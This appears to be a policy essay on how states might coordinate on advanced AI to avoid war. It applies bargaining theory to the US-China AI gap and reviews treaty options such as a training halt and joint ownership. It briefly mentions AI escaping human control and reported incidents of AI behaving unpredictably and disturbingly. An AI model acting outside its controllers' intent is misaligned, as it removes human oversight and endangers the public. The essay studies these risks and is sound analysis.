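# Coordinating Advanced AI Between States to Prevent War

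## The problem: states that control their AI and still fear each other

States can coordinate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by using treaties, informal understandings and standing contacts to limit what they build or what they do with it. One of several reasons to do so is the fear of war. Two heavily armed states, each with powerful AI that follows orders, could fight because neither can tolerate what the other might soon be able to do.

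An *AI power* is a state that has very advanced AI systems and can direct their use. *Controllable AI* reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, whether or not their aims are good for others. For example, a system that helps one government blockade another's ports is controllable if it does what that government intends.

### Three dangers

Public argument about advanced AI tends to treat three dangers as one. An AI system may escape control and do things that no government ordered. A small group, such as a terrorist cell, may use AI to do damage that once took the resources of a state. Or states may fight each other even though their AI works as intended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, includes all three among the risks that parties to a treaty might want to reduce: autonomous AI, misuse such as engineered pandemics, and military AI that makes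 mutual deterrence fail. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, separates accidents, misuse and violent conflict in much the same way in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

No government gains from AI that obeys nobody or from a plague made by a private individual, so even bitter rivals can work together to prevent both without giving up much that they want. Cooperating to prevent war between AI powers is harder, because what one state fears is often what the other is trying to get.

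Finke points out that states signing a treaty to limit AI need to agree on the reason for the limit as well as the limit itself, or they will not agree on when to relax it. Suppose one state signs because it fears runaway AI, and its rival signs because it fears being overpowered. If engineers then solve the control problem, the first state will want the limits lifted, but its rival will have more reason to worry than before, because the first state's AI will be a more reliable tool.

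The dangers also make each other worse. Brundage argues that fierce competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, so fear of a rival makes loss of control more likely. There is no guarantee that AI will be controllable. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, mentions a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. This section makes the generous assumption that states can control their AI in order to show what would remain to be done if the engineers succeeded.

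### Why obedience does not bring peace

A controllable AI system carries out its state's aims, but control does not reconcile those aims with another state's when they conflict. Torges's 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. The American and Soviet governments shared enough ordinary human values to regard total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war.

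Torges doubts, for two reasons, that more skilled negotiators, or even AI advisers with superhuman skill, would find a way to avoid war. Several settlements may each leave both sides better off than fighting, but the sides must agree on one, and each prefers a different one. He imagines a party that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, with war to follow if the other party refuses. If the two have different ideas of an acceptable offer, they fight. Refusing can make sense even then, because a party known to accept anything invites insulting offers, and a standing policy of refusing them protects against that.

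His other reason is that governments can hold different beliefs. One may think its threat is credible while its opponent thinks it is a bluff. More intelligence does not necessarily resolve the disagreement, because many starting beliefs are reasonable and no rule of individual rationality determines which one to hold.

Torges cites some evidence from humans that ideas of fairness depend on upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Henrich and colleagues found that average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems that rival developers train separately could diverge in a similar way. This evidence is suggestive at best, because individuals playing for small sums are very different from governments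 with missiles, and Torges is mainly concerned with AI systems that do the bargaining themselves. Still, humans have the same two difficulties when they keep the decision. The bargaining theory of war explains more exactly why states fail to settle even when both would lose by fighting.

AI raises the stakes because it could give one state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. A rival can fear this without believing that the leader is malicious, because the leader's intentions or government could change later, when no other state would be strong enough to resist.

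Even a lead of a few months, which sounds too small to be decisive, might grow if AI helps to build better AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns of an approaching threshold at which AI-assisted research engineering could speed up AI development itself (CNAS, 2026). Whoever reached it first might pull further ahead. Nobody has shown that a lead would grow enough to become decisive, but a government planning for the worst will act without proof.

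### The AI powers and the gap between them

The United States and China are currently the two leading AI powers. Finke outlines a treaty among the NATO states and China, and assumes that any country that might stay outside it has much less AI capability, though not a negligible amount.

Every AI model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one Capabilities Index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. Finke's July 2026 paper uses the seven-month figure.

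An official American estimate is slightly higher. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. Its method, borrowed from school examinations, gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly twelve times those of DeepSeek's model. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, so its estimate warrants some caution, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and Epoch's independent figure is close.

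Later estimates stay in that region or go a little above it:

- On hacking and related skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, where the leading closed models stood six to seven months earlier. It is the strongest model in Epoch's cyber ranking that anyone can download.
- In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* started from the same six or seven months and added about two, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release.
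- In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. The firm had recently changed its method in ways that cost Chinese models some ground.

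Other reports describe near parity. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap between the top models, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A gap of a few percent in score can be consistent with a gap of several months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months is worth about eight points on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

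How far one model appears to lag another also depends on the test. Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them got everything working. They differed mainly in price, from $11.91 for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The task was too easy to show which models were more capable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American state institutes, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. Hard tasks matter more for questions of war, and a lag of six to nine months on those tasks is a fair reading of the evidence at the end of 2026.

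The gap in computing power is far wider. ChinaTalk, citing an estimate from the think tank IFP, reports that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The present lead therefore depends partly on how much Chinese companies can learn from American products. Washington is trying to limit that learning and is also restricting access to chips. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that since 19 November 2026 Chinese companies have needed an American licence to use large amounts of advanced US computing hardware in data centres abroad.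 Moonshot may now take a year or more between major models, up from six months.

In both the United States and China, companies build the leading models, which complicates the idea that a state "has" advanced AI. China's developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The government sets the direction through national plans. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, describes how Beijing has supported the industry by making data a formal factor of production.

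The American government tests models, controls chip exports and treats the copying of company models as a security matter. A White House memorandum of April 2026, which CNAS discusses, accused entities based mainly in China of copying models on an industrial scale. Companies also support such policies when they benefit from them. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls to preserve America's advantage in computing power, which would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

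However, companies and governments can want different things. El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some kind of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing appears willing to accept one. A foreign government would therefore be unwise to treat a company's promise as a promise from that company's government.

### What a state can do when a rival pulls ahead

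A government that sees a rival drawing away has five broad choices, and it can combine them.

A state that fears a rival's AI can acquiesce. Most small countries have no alternative, and great powers have done it more often than one might expect. Britain gave up its primacy to the United States without a fight, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to keep its monopoly of the atomic bomb. Acquiescence carries no immediate risk of war, but it leaves the state dependent on the goodwill of whoever wins.

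A state that is behind in AI can try to catch up, as China is doing. The leader then tries to stop it, and each side's precautions look like aggression to the other. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". A Chinese official could use the same reasoning to argue for speeding up.

An agreement would set terms before either side has systems that frighten the other into acting. It is the only choice that could spare the weaker state both domination and war, but it requires each government to believe the other's promises. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own development and still keep its lead, and might not need a deal with China to do so. Slowing down may reassure people who worry about accidents, but it would not reassure a Chinese government worried about the American lead.

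A state can also try *deterrence*, which means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect that the action will fail or do it more harm than good. The state could threaten sanctions, like those that helped bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015, or sabotage. Under the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), for example, rivals would disable any AI project that aimed at dominance. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that many such attacks could stay covert. A state that cannot tell who attacked it will struggle to carry out a threat to retaliate.

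Finally, a state can attack. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges, which delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China each have a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a first attack, which makes open war between them close to suicidal.

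The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection, thinks AI is unlikely to take that protection away. He argues that a disarming first strike would have to work perfectly without any realistic rehearsal, against an opponent that could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. He concludes that even a state with a huge AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal, and he worries more about small groups with terrible weapons. If he is right, a decisive strategic advantage would be very hard to win.

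But his argument can help keep the peace only if leaders believe it. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whatever it can really do. A government may strike because it is convinced, even wrongly, that its deterrent will soon be worthless. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in this period of uncertainty, before governments know what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Brundage in effect replies that the race is dangerous because it is fast. They agree that a government may have to decide without knowing how strong its rival is.

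### The order of the work

Designing an arrangement between AI powers means solving several problems in order. The designer first needs to identify what would cause the fighting, because a remedy for states misjudging each other's strength does little if the problem is that they don't trust each other's promises. The designer can then choose whether to limit the development of AI, particular capabilities, or certain uses. States will then negotiate the terms, including who gains, who belongs and how a member may leave. Each side also needs a reason to believe that the other will keep its word after the balance of power shifts, and a way to check that it does. Deterrence has to cover the breaches that these checks reveal, as well as cases where no deal exists. Accidents and false alarms will cause crises even among states that keep their promises, so governments need a way to talk during them.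 Finally, governments need to decide how much of the negotiating, committing and enforcing they can safely hand to AI systems.

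## Working out why two AI powers might fight

War destroys lives, money and equipment on both sides. The two governments could have avoided these losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war produces. Anyone who wants to prevent a war therefore needs to know what stops the governments from agreeing.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight for things they could get with far less loss by negotiating, and most formal work on the causes of war has framed the question the same way. He found that several familiar explanations don't answer it. For instance, the lack of a world government explains why nobody stops states from fighting, but not why they would choose war over a less destructive settlement.

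### The bargain that war throws away

Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and A's chance of winning, p, is 0.5. Each state also loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can therefore expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war.

A should prefer any peaceful share above 0.4 to war. B should prefer any deal that leaves it more than 0.4, so A's share must be below 0.6. Every division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both than war. These divisions form the *bargaining range*. In general, it runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

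The range still exists when one state is stronger. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would get a worse deal, but both states would still do better by signing it than by fighting. So a large gap between two states' AI does not by itself explain why they would go to war.

The result depends on leaders not liking to gamble with their country's survival. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked such gambles, though Hitler may have. The result also depends on treating each state as a single actor that knows its own interests. Fearon accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics cause wars too, but argues that we have to understand why rational states would fight before we can judge how much these other causes add.

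### Hidden strength and reasons to bluff

Even when a bargaining range exists, the two governments may be unable to find it, because each knows things about its own weapons and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose A and B, working from different information, each put their own chance of winning at 0.7. After subtracting the 0.1 it would lose by fighting, each expects 0.6 from war and demands at least that much, but there is only 1 to divide between them. With these losses, agreement becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

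Ignorance alone is not enough to cause a war, because the two states could share what they know. They fail to do so because each can gain by misleading the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have dismissed any claim about that improvement as a boast, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making its plan less likely to work.

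AI could make strength even harder to judge. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, American and British aircraft picked up the radioactive traces on paper filters. According to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, there will probably be no equivalent way to detect an AI breakthrough. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory to a war between AI systems and people, but two of its reasons for expecting misjudgement also hold between states: AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought a war with the weapons they would make possible. Cyber weapons also recreate Japan's difficulty, because a state that proves it can break into a rival's network shows the rival what to repair.

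Governments can also agree about who would win and still misjudge how much the other side minds fighting. In the even contest, A might think there is a 60 percent chance that war would lower B's payoff by 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it would lower it by only 0.1. A can safely demand 0.6, which B will accept either way, or demand 0.8, which B will accept only if war would lower its payoff by 0.3. If B refuses, A expects 0.4 from war, so the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 to A, slightly more than the safe one. If A makes the larger demand for this reason, it accepts a 40 percent risk of a war that neither side wants.

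B cannot remove the risk by announcing that it would fight, because it would say so whether or not it meant it. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A threat becomes believable when the state making it has to sacrifice or risk something, but the acts that show resolve most clearly, such as mobilising an army, can bring war closer.

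Fearon assumes that two rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate. Torges would disagree, because he thinks reasonable parties can start from different beliefs. If he is right, AI powers that shared test results would narrow their disagreement but might not end it.

### A promise that a rising power cannot keep

Some wars begin or continue after the uncertainty has cleared. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more confident during 1939 that it understood what Hitler wanted, which made it more willing to fight. After a few years of a long civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength and tactics well, yet they keep fighting.

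Powell's explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides would like fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. The problem is most serious when power is shifting. A state that expects to be weaker later may attack while it still has a chance, which is called *preventive war*.

Suppose that each year A and B divide a pie worth 1. A proposes the division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A war fixes the shares permanently and reduces each side's income by 0.1 a year from then on. Both discount the future at a factor of 0.9, so a benefit next year counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. A permanent income of 1 a year is therefore worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war this year, but its progress in AI will raise that chance to 0.9 from next year.

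If B fights now, it can expect (1 − 0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 4.

If B waits until next year, a war would bring it 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0, so A could offer it nothing and B would have no reason to refuse. The most A can offer B to keep the peace is the whole pie this year. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to B, while war this year is worth 4, so B attacks.

War now would be worth only 4 to each of the two powers, A and B, while a permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each. A would gladly promise that split today. But B knows that by next year A could expect 8 from a war, and so would demand a new division.

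Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. B can fear this without believing that A is wicked, or even that A will ever attack. A Chinese government could reason this way without expecting an American invasion. An American government that expected China to take the lead could reason the same way.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what AI will do to a state's chance of winning a war. But they make it possible to work out what would restore peace:

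- A guarantee that B will get at least a third of the pie in every later year. Peace is then worth 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 to B, as much as war. A would keep two thirds from next year on, worth 6 to it today, so it should want to give the guarantee if it can find a way to make it binding.
- A war that costs B more than 0.4 a year instead of 0.1. Fighting now would then be worth less than 1.
- A smaller shift. If A's chance of winning rises to no more than about 0.57, B can still insist on a third of the pie later, because it could get that much by fighting.

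B may also be unsure whether the shift will come. If it does not, B keeps its present bargaining power, which is worth 4 from next year on, or 3.6 in today's terms. If the probability of the shift is q, waiting is worth at most 1 + 3.6 × (1 − q), which falls below 4 when q is above one sixth. So B attacks whenever it puts the probability above about 17 percent, even if it thinks the shift is unlikely.

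Caring about the future makes B more dangerous here, contrary to the idea that far-sighted governments keep the peace. If B's discount factor were 0.5, war would be worth only 0.8 to it, and a generous offer in the first year would be enough to prevent war.

The rule that A makes all the offers favours A, but changing it would not prevent war here. Powell's general condition allows for this. After the shift, A could get 0.8 a year by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and B could keep at most 0.2 however hard it bargained. Peace would then be worth 2.8 to B, still less than the 4 it could get by fighting now. Who makes the offers matters for moderate shifts, when A's later chance of winning is between about 0.57 and 0.77. In that range, giving B more say in later negotiations could prevent the war without any other guarantee.

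Fearon's model treats the cost of war as a one-time loss, while in Powell's, as in the example, war destroys part of the pie in every period. If B lost 0.1 only once, attacking now would be worth 4.9 and would tempt it even more. A one-time loss would have to equal about four years of the whole pie to deter B.

### Other ways for a deal to fail

A large advantage to striking first can also make peaceful bargains unenforceable. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With war costs of 0.1 each, no division is safe if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 0.2. Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been that large. He thinks that even in 1914 it mainly narrowed the room for agreement, which made other problems worse.

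AI could add to this pressure if it made nuclear forces look vulnerable. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to integrate AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A state that doubts its forces would survive a first strike has more reason to let machines react quickly, which leaves its rival less time to correct a mistake.

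Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips are similar, because a state that receives them can bargain harder later.

However, Fearon later showed that two sides can keep adjusting without a war if each concession adds only a little to the rival's strength. Powell found that for concessions to lead to war, a single one has to greatly raise the rival's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the pie, as in the worked example, the increase has to be at least 25 percentage points. A transfer that let a state automate its AI research might have that effect, but a single shipment of chips is unlikely to.

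If only one state can come first in AI, dominance cannot be shared, but this alone is unlikely to cause a war. Fearon accepts that indivisible goods could cause war in principle, but he doubts that this happens often, since states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If each state had an even chance of winning a war, they could toss a coin for the prize instead and avoid the destruction of fighting, but the loser of the toss would have no reason to hand it over. Powell therefore names only two broad reasons that bargaining fails, information and commitment. This is fairly good news for AI powers, because the difficulty lies in enforcing a deal rather than in the nature of the technology.

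Peace can also become too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever would drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and he considered whether the country might have a duty to attack first. In the example, with power stable at 0.5, an equal split is worth 5 to each state and a war is worth 4. If the arms needed to protect the split cost a state more than 0.1 a year, and victory would end that expense, fighting becomes the better choice. An AI race with no end could impose such costs.

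Leaders may also have their own reasons to go to war. Powell describes a governing faction that fights because victory would improve its chances of staying in power, even though the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. Better information about the rival or a promise from it would not remove this motive.

### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

In the worked example, AI raised A's chance of winning to 0.9 and war did B very little damage. Both assumptions are doubtful for nuclear-armed states. B stops wanting to attack once the damage from war exceeds 0.4 a year, or four fifths of what it expects to win, and nuclear retaliation would surely do more damage than that. The danger in this example therefore depends on whether AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage.

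*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites forthcoming work in which Coates concludes that AI is unlikely to confer such an advantage, because its holder would need to reduce the harm from retaliation below a disastrous level and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar view in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They argue that a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still fail. From an arsenal of 600 warheads, for instance, 30 would survive. Some states also have systems meant to launch a retaliatory strike even after an attack has disabled their command networks.

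Others think this is too confident. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical to disable silos, mobile launchers and submarines at the same time. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* concedes that the attacker has to do several difficult things at once, including preventing the victim from launching on warning, but argues that a state with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough.

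An OpenAI paper on international security shows why time matters by considering a world in which AI packs a century of military science into every decade. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value depends on being hard to find. In such a world, before the last of them was first deployed, science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of their service life. OpenAI does not predict this. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods before states had time to adapt.

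Which side is right depends largely on how quickly AI improves weapons. If the improvement takes many years, defenders have time to adapt, and the sceptics have the stronger case. The argument that AI could disarm a major nuclear power requires a sudden lead in military technology as well as a lead in AI models.

But Winter-Levy said in the interview with Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". A state with far better AI might outgrow its rival economically, read its communications or draw away its allies without giving it a reason to launch missiles. The weaker state could lose much of its influence while keeping its deterrent. Fear of that loss is close to what Fearon means by fear of the coming peace, and it could justify a hostile act short of war even if Coates is right.

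### How likely is a preventive attack?

Patell and Guest find that experts disagree widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed MAIM, at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the think tank RAND at the low end. Neither group has a solid record to draw on, because no state has yet faced a rival with a decisive lead in AI.

Each view has some historical support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Yet Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear made them more willing to take risks but did not cause the war by itself. The political scientist Jack Levy likewise argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves. American restraint during its atomic monopoly also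 counts against the pessimists, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute that restraint to ethical and political constraints.

An analyst should not assume that only the state falling behind in AI might attack. Shifting-power models predict that a rising state will keep the peace because it expects to be stronger later. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were both weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

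In the example, B would attack if it believed the probability of the shift exceeded 17 percent, even if the shift were impossible. Patell and Guest list three things that a rival of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival gives each of these a probability of 50 percent, assuming that the ones before it are true. The combined probability is 12.5 percent, which is below the threshold, but at 60 percent each it is nearly 22 percent, which is above. A modest change in opinion about each question could lead the rival to attack instead of waiting.

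Patell and Guest also calculate that a rival should refrain from attacking only if the chance of a restrained government later turning aggressive is no greater than the loss from fighting divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as fighting, the rival should refrain only if it sees at most a 10 percent chance that a future president will turn aggressive.

Foreign governments may also mistake a company's work for a state project. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the success of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. An announcement meant for investors could therefore make the Chinese government more afraid of war.

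On this evidence, an open preventive war between the United States and China is unlikely, because each can still destroy the other. Sabotage or a cyberattack on an AI project is more plausible. The attacker would expect to lose far less, and B attacked in the example because it would lose little by fighting. The danger is that the victim might treat a limited attack as the start of a larger one.

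### Telling the causes apart

Most real disputes mix several causes, but each leaves somewhat different traces in what governments say and do.

| Suspected cause | What an analyst would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Hidden strength or resolve | The two sides give very different estimates of who is ahead or who would fight. Tests and demonstrations change their demands. |
| Shifting power | They agree on the direction of the trend. The weaker side talks about deadlines and asks for guarantees about later years. |
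| First-strike advantage | The fear concerns hours or days. Governments disperse their forces, put them on alert or shorten the time for human decisions. |
| A disputed source of power | One side refuses a concession of little value in itself because of what the other could demand afterwards. |
| A good that seems indivisible | One side rejects sharing, compensation and taking turns, even with firm guarantees. |
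| The cost of deterrence | Leaders accept that deterrence works but complain that they cannot afford it for ever. |
| Leaders' private interests | Officials whose careers depend on confrontation block terms that would benefit the country. |

The most useful test is to ask how both governments would react if they learned the whole truth. If they would calm down, the main problem is hidden information. If the weaker one would become more alarmed, as Britain did in 1939, the main problem is that the governments cannot make credible commitments. A government's refusal to share information does not settle the question, because the government might be hiding either weakness or a plan to dominate.

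Both problems are visible between the United States and China. Estimates of the gap between their models conflict, so either side could easily misjudge it. David Sacks's concern with every month of the American lead is a concern about shifting power.

Shared testing would help if it showed that the lead was smaller or less useful in war than Beijing feared. If it instead confirmed that the lead was growing quickly and had military value, the two governments would need a limit on the shift in power, or a guarantee about what the stronger side could do afterward.

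## Choosing what to limit: development, capabilities or uses

States can slow or shrink a shift in power by limiting the development of AI, putting it under joint ownership, giving up particular capabilities, or only promising not to use AI in certain ways. Each option requires less of the signatories than the one before it, and generally does less to limit the shift.

The worked example shows roughly how much restraint peace requires. State B attacked because A's chance of winning would jump from 0.5 to 0.9 in a year. Suppose an agreement spreads the same rise evenly over six years. War is worth 4 to B today. If B waits a year, war will be worth 3.33, or 3 today after discounting. A can make up the difference of 1 by giving B the whole pie this year. In later years a smaller share is enough, falling to two thirds in the sixth. B never gains by attacking, although A ends up just as strong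 as it would have without the agreement. A slower race can therefore keep the peace without a halt, if the leader is willing to give up large shares of the pie along the way.

### Limiting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about AI escaping human control, has published a full draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and proposes that states stop anyone from building it. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about loss of control, but they also expect a halt to make war less likely, since some AI capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt states to strike first.

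Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model.
- For models that existed before the treaty, the ceiling on further training is 10²³ FLOP.
- Permitted training above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Smaller training runs need no permission.

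These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, so a cheat using small clusters could not reach it quickly. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs is much easier to evade.

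Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years anyone could do with 10²² FLOP, without needing permission, what takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. The restrictions would cover work on more capable general AI and work that makes cheating harder to detect, while self-driving cars and other narrow applications could continue. The draft relies partly on there being few people able to do the forbidden research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so that inspectors could interview them.

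An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the system. It could act only when both agreed, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Inspections of suspected sites would also need the Council's approval, so under its general voting rule either country could block one. The draft partly offsets this by supporting each side's own intelligence gathering.

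People could keep using existing AI. This makes the treaty easier to accept, but a state that broke it would already have chips and could move fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

A halt to training that leaves existing AI in use would also not completely freeze the balance of power, because a state could still run more copies of its current models and use them in more of its armed forces. China, which has far less computing power than the United States, might see the treaty as making its second place permanent. The United States would also have reason to object, because it would give up the chance to extend its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that drawback and list others: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and investors, secrets leaking through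 inspections, and surveillance powers that governments could abuse.

The treaty could fail if a state ran a secret project or a country stayed outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. A government that suspected a secret project might also abandon the treaty and try to build superintelligence first, by the same reasoning that leads states to start preventive wars.

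Delay makes the plan weaker. Scher and colleagues thought the terms would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at the time. But they warned that limits on training would not be enough once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, and that states would then also have to control what existing models do. They conceded that the political will for a halt did not exist and suggested building up to one through smaller steps.

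States probably do not need a halt lasting decades just to prevent war. In the example, spreading the shift over six years was enough. A ceiling that rose on an agreed schedule could have a similar effect, but a government that signed because it feared runaway AI would object, which is the disagreement Finke warned of.

### Building it together

Joint ownership would let development continue but take the most powerful systems out of national control. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal doubted that inspectors could keep national nuclear plants from serving military ends. It recommended that an international authority own the uranium and run all the dangerous plants, so that any such plant under national control would be a clear violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no government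 would get far ahead of the rest by seizing those on its soil.

Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations that June. He insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

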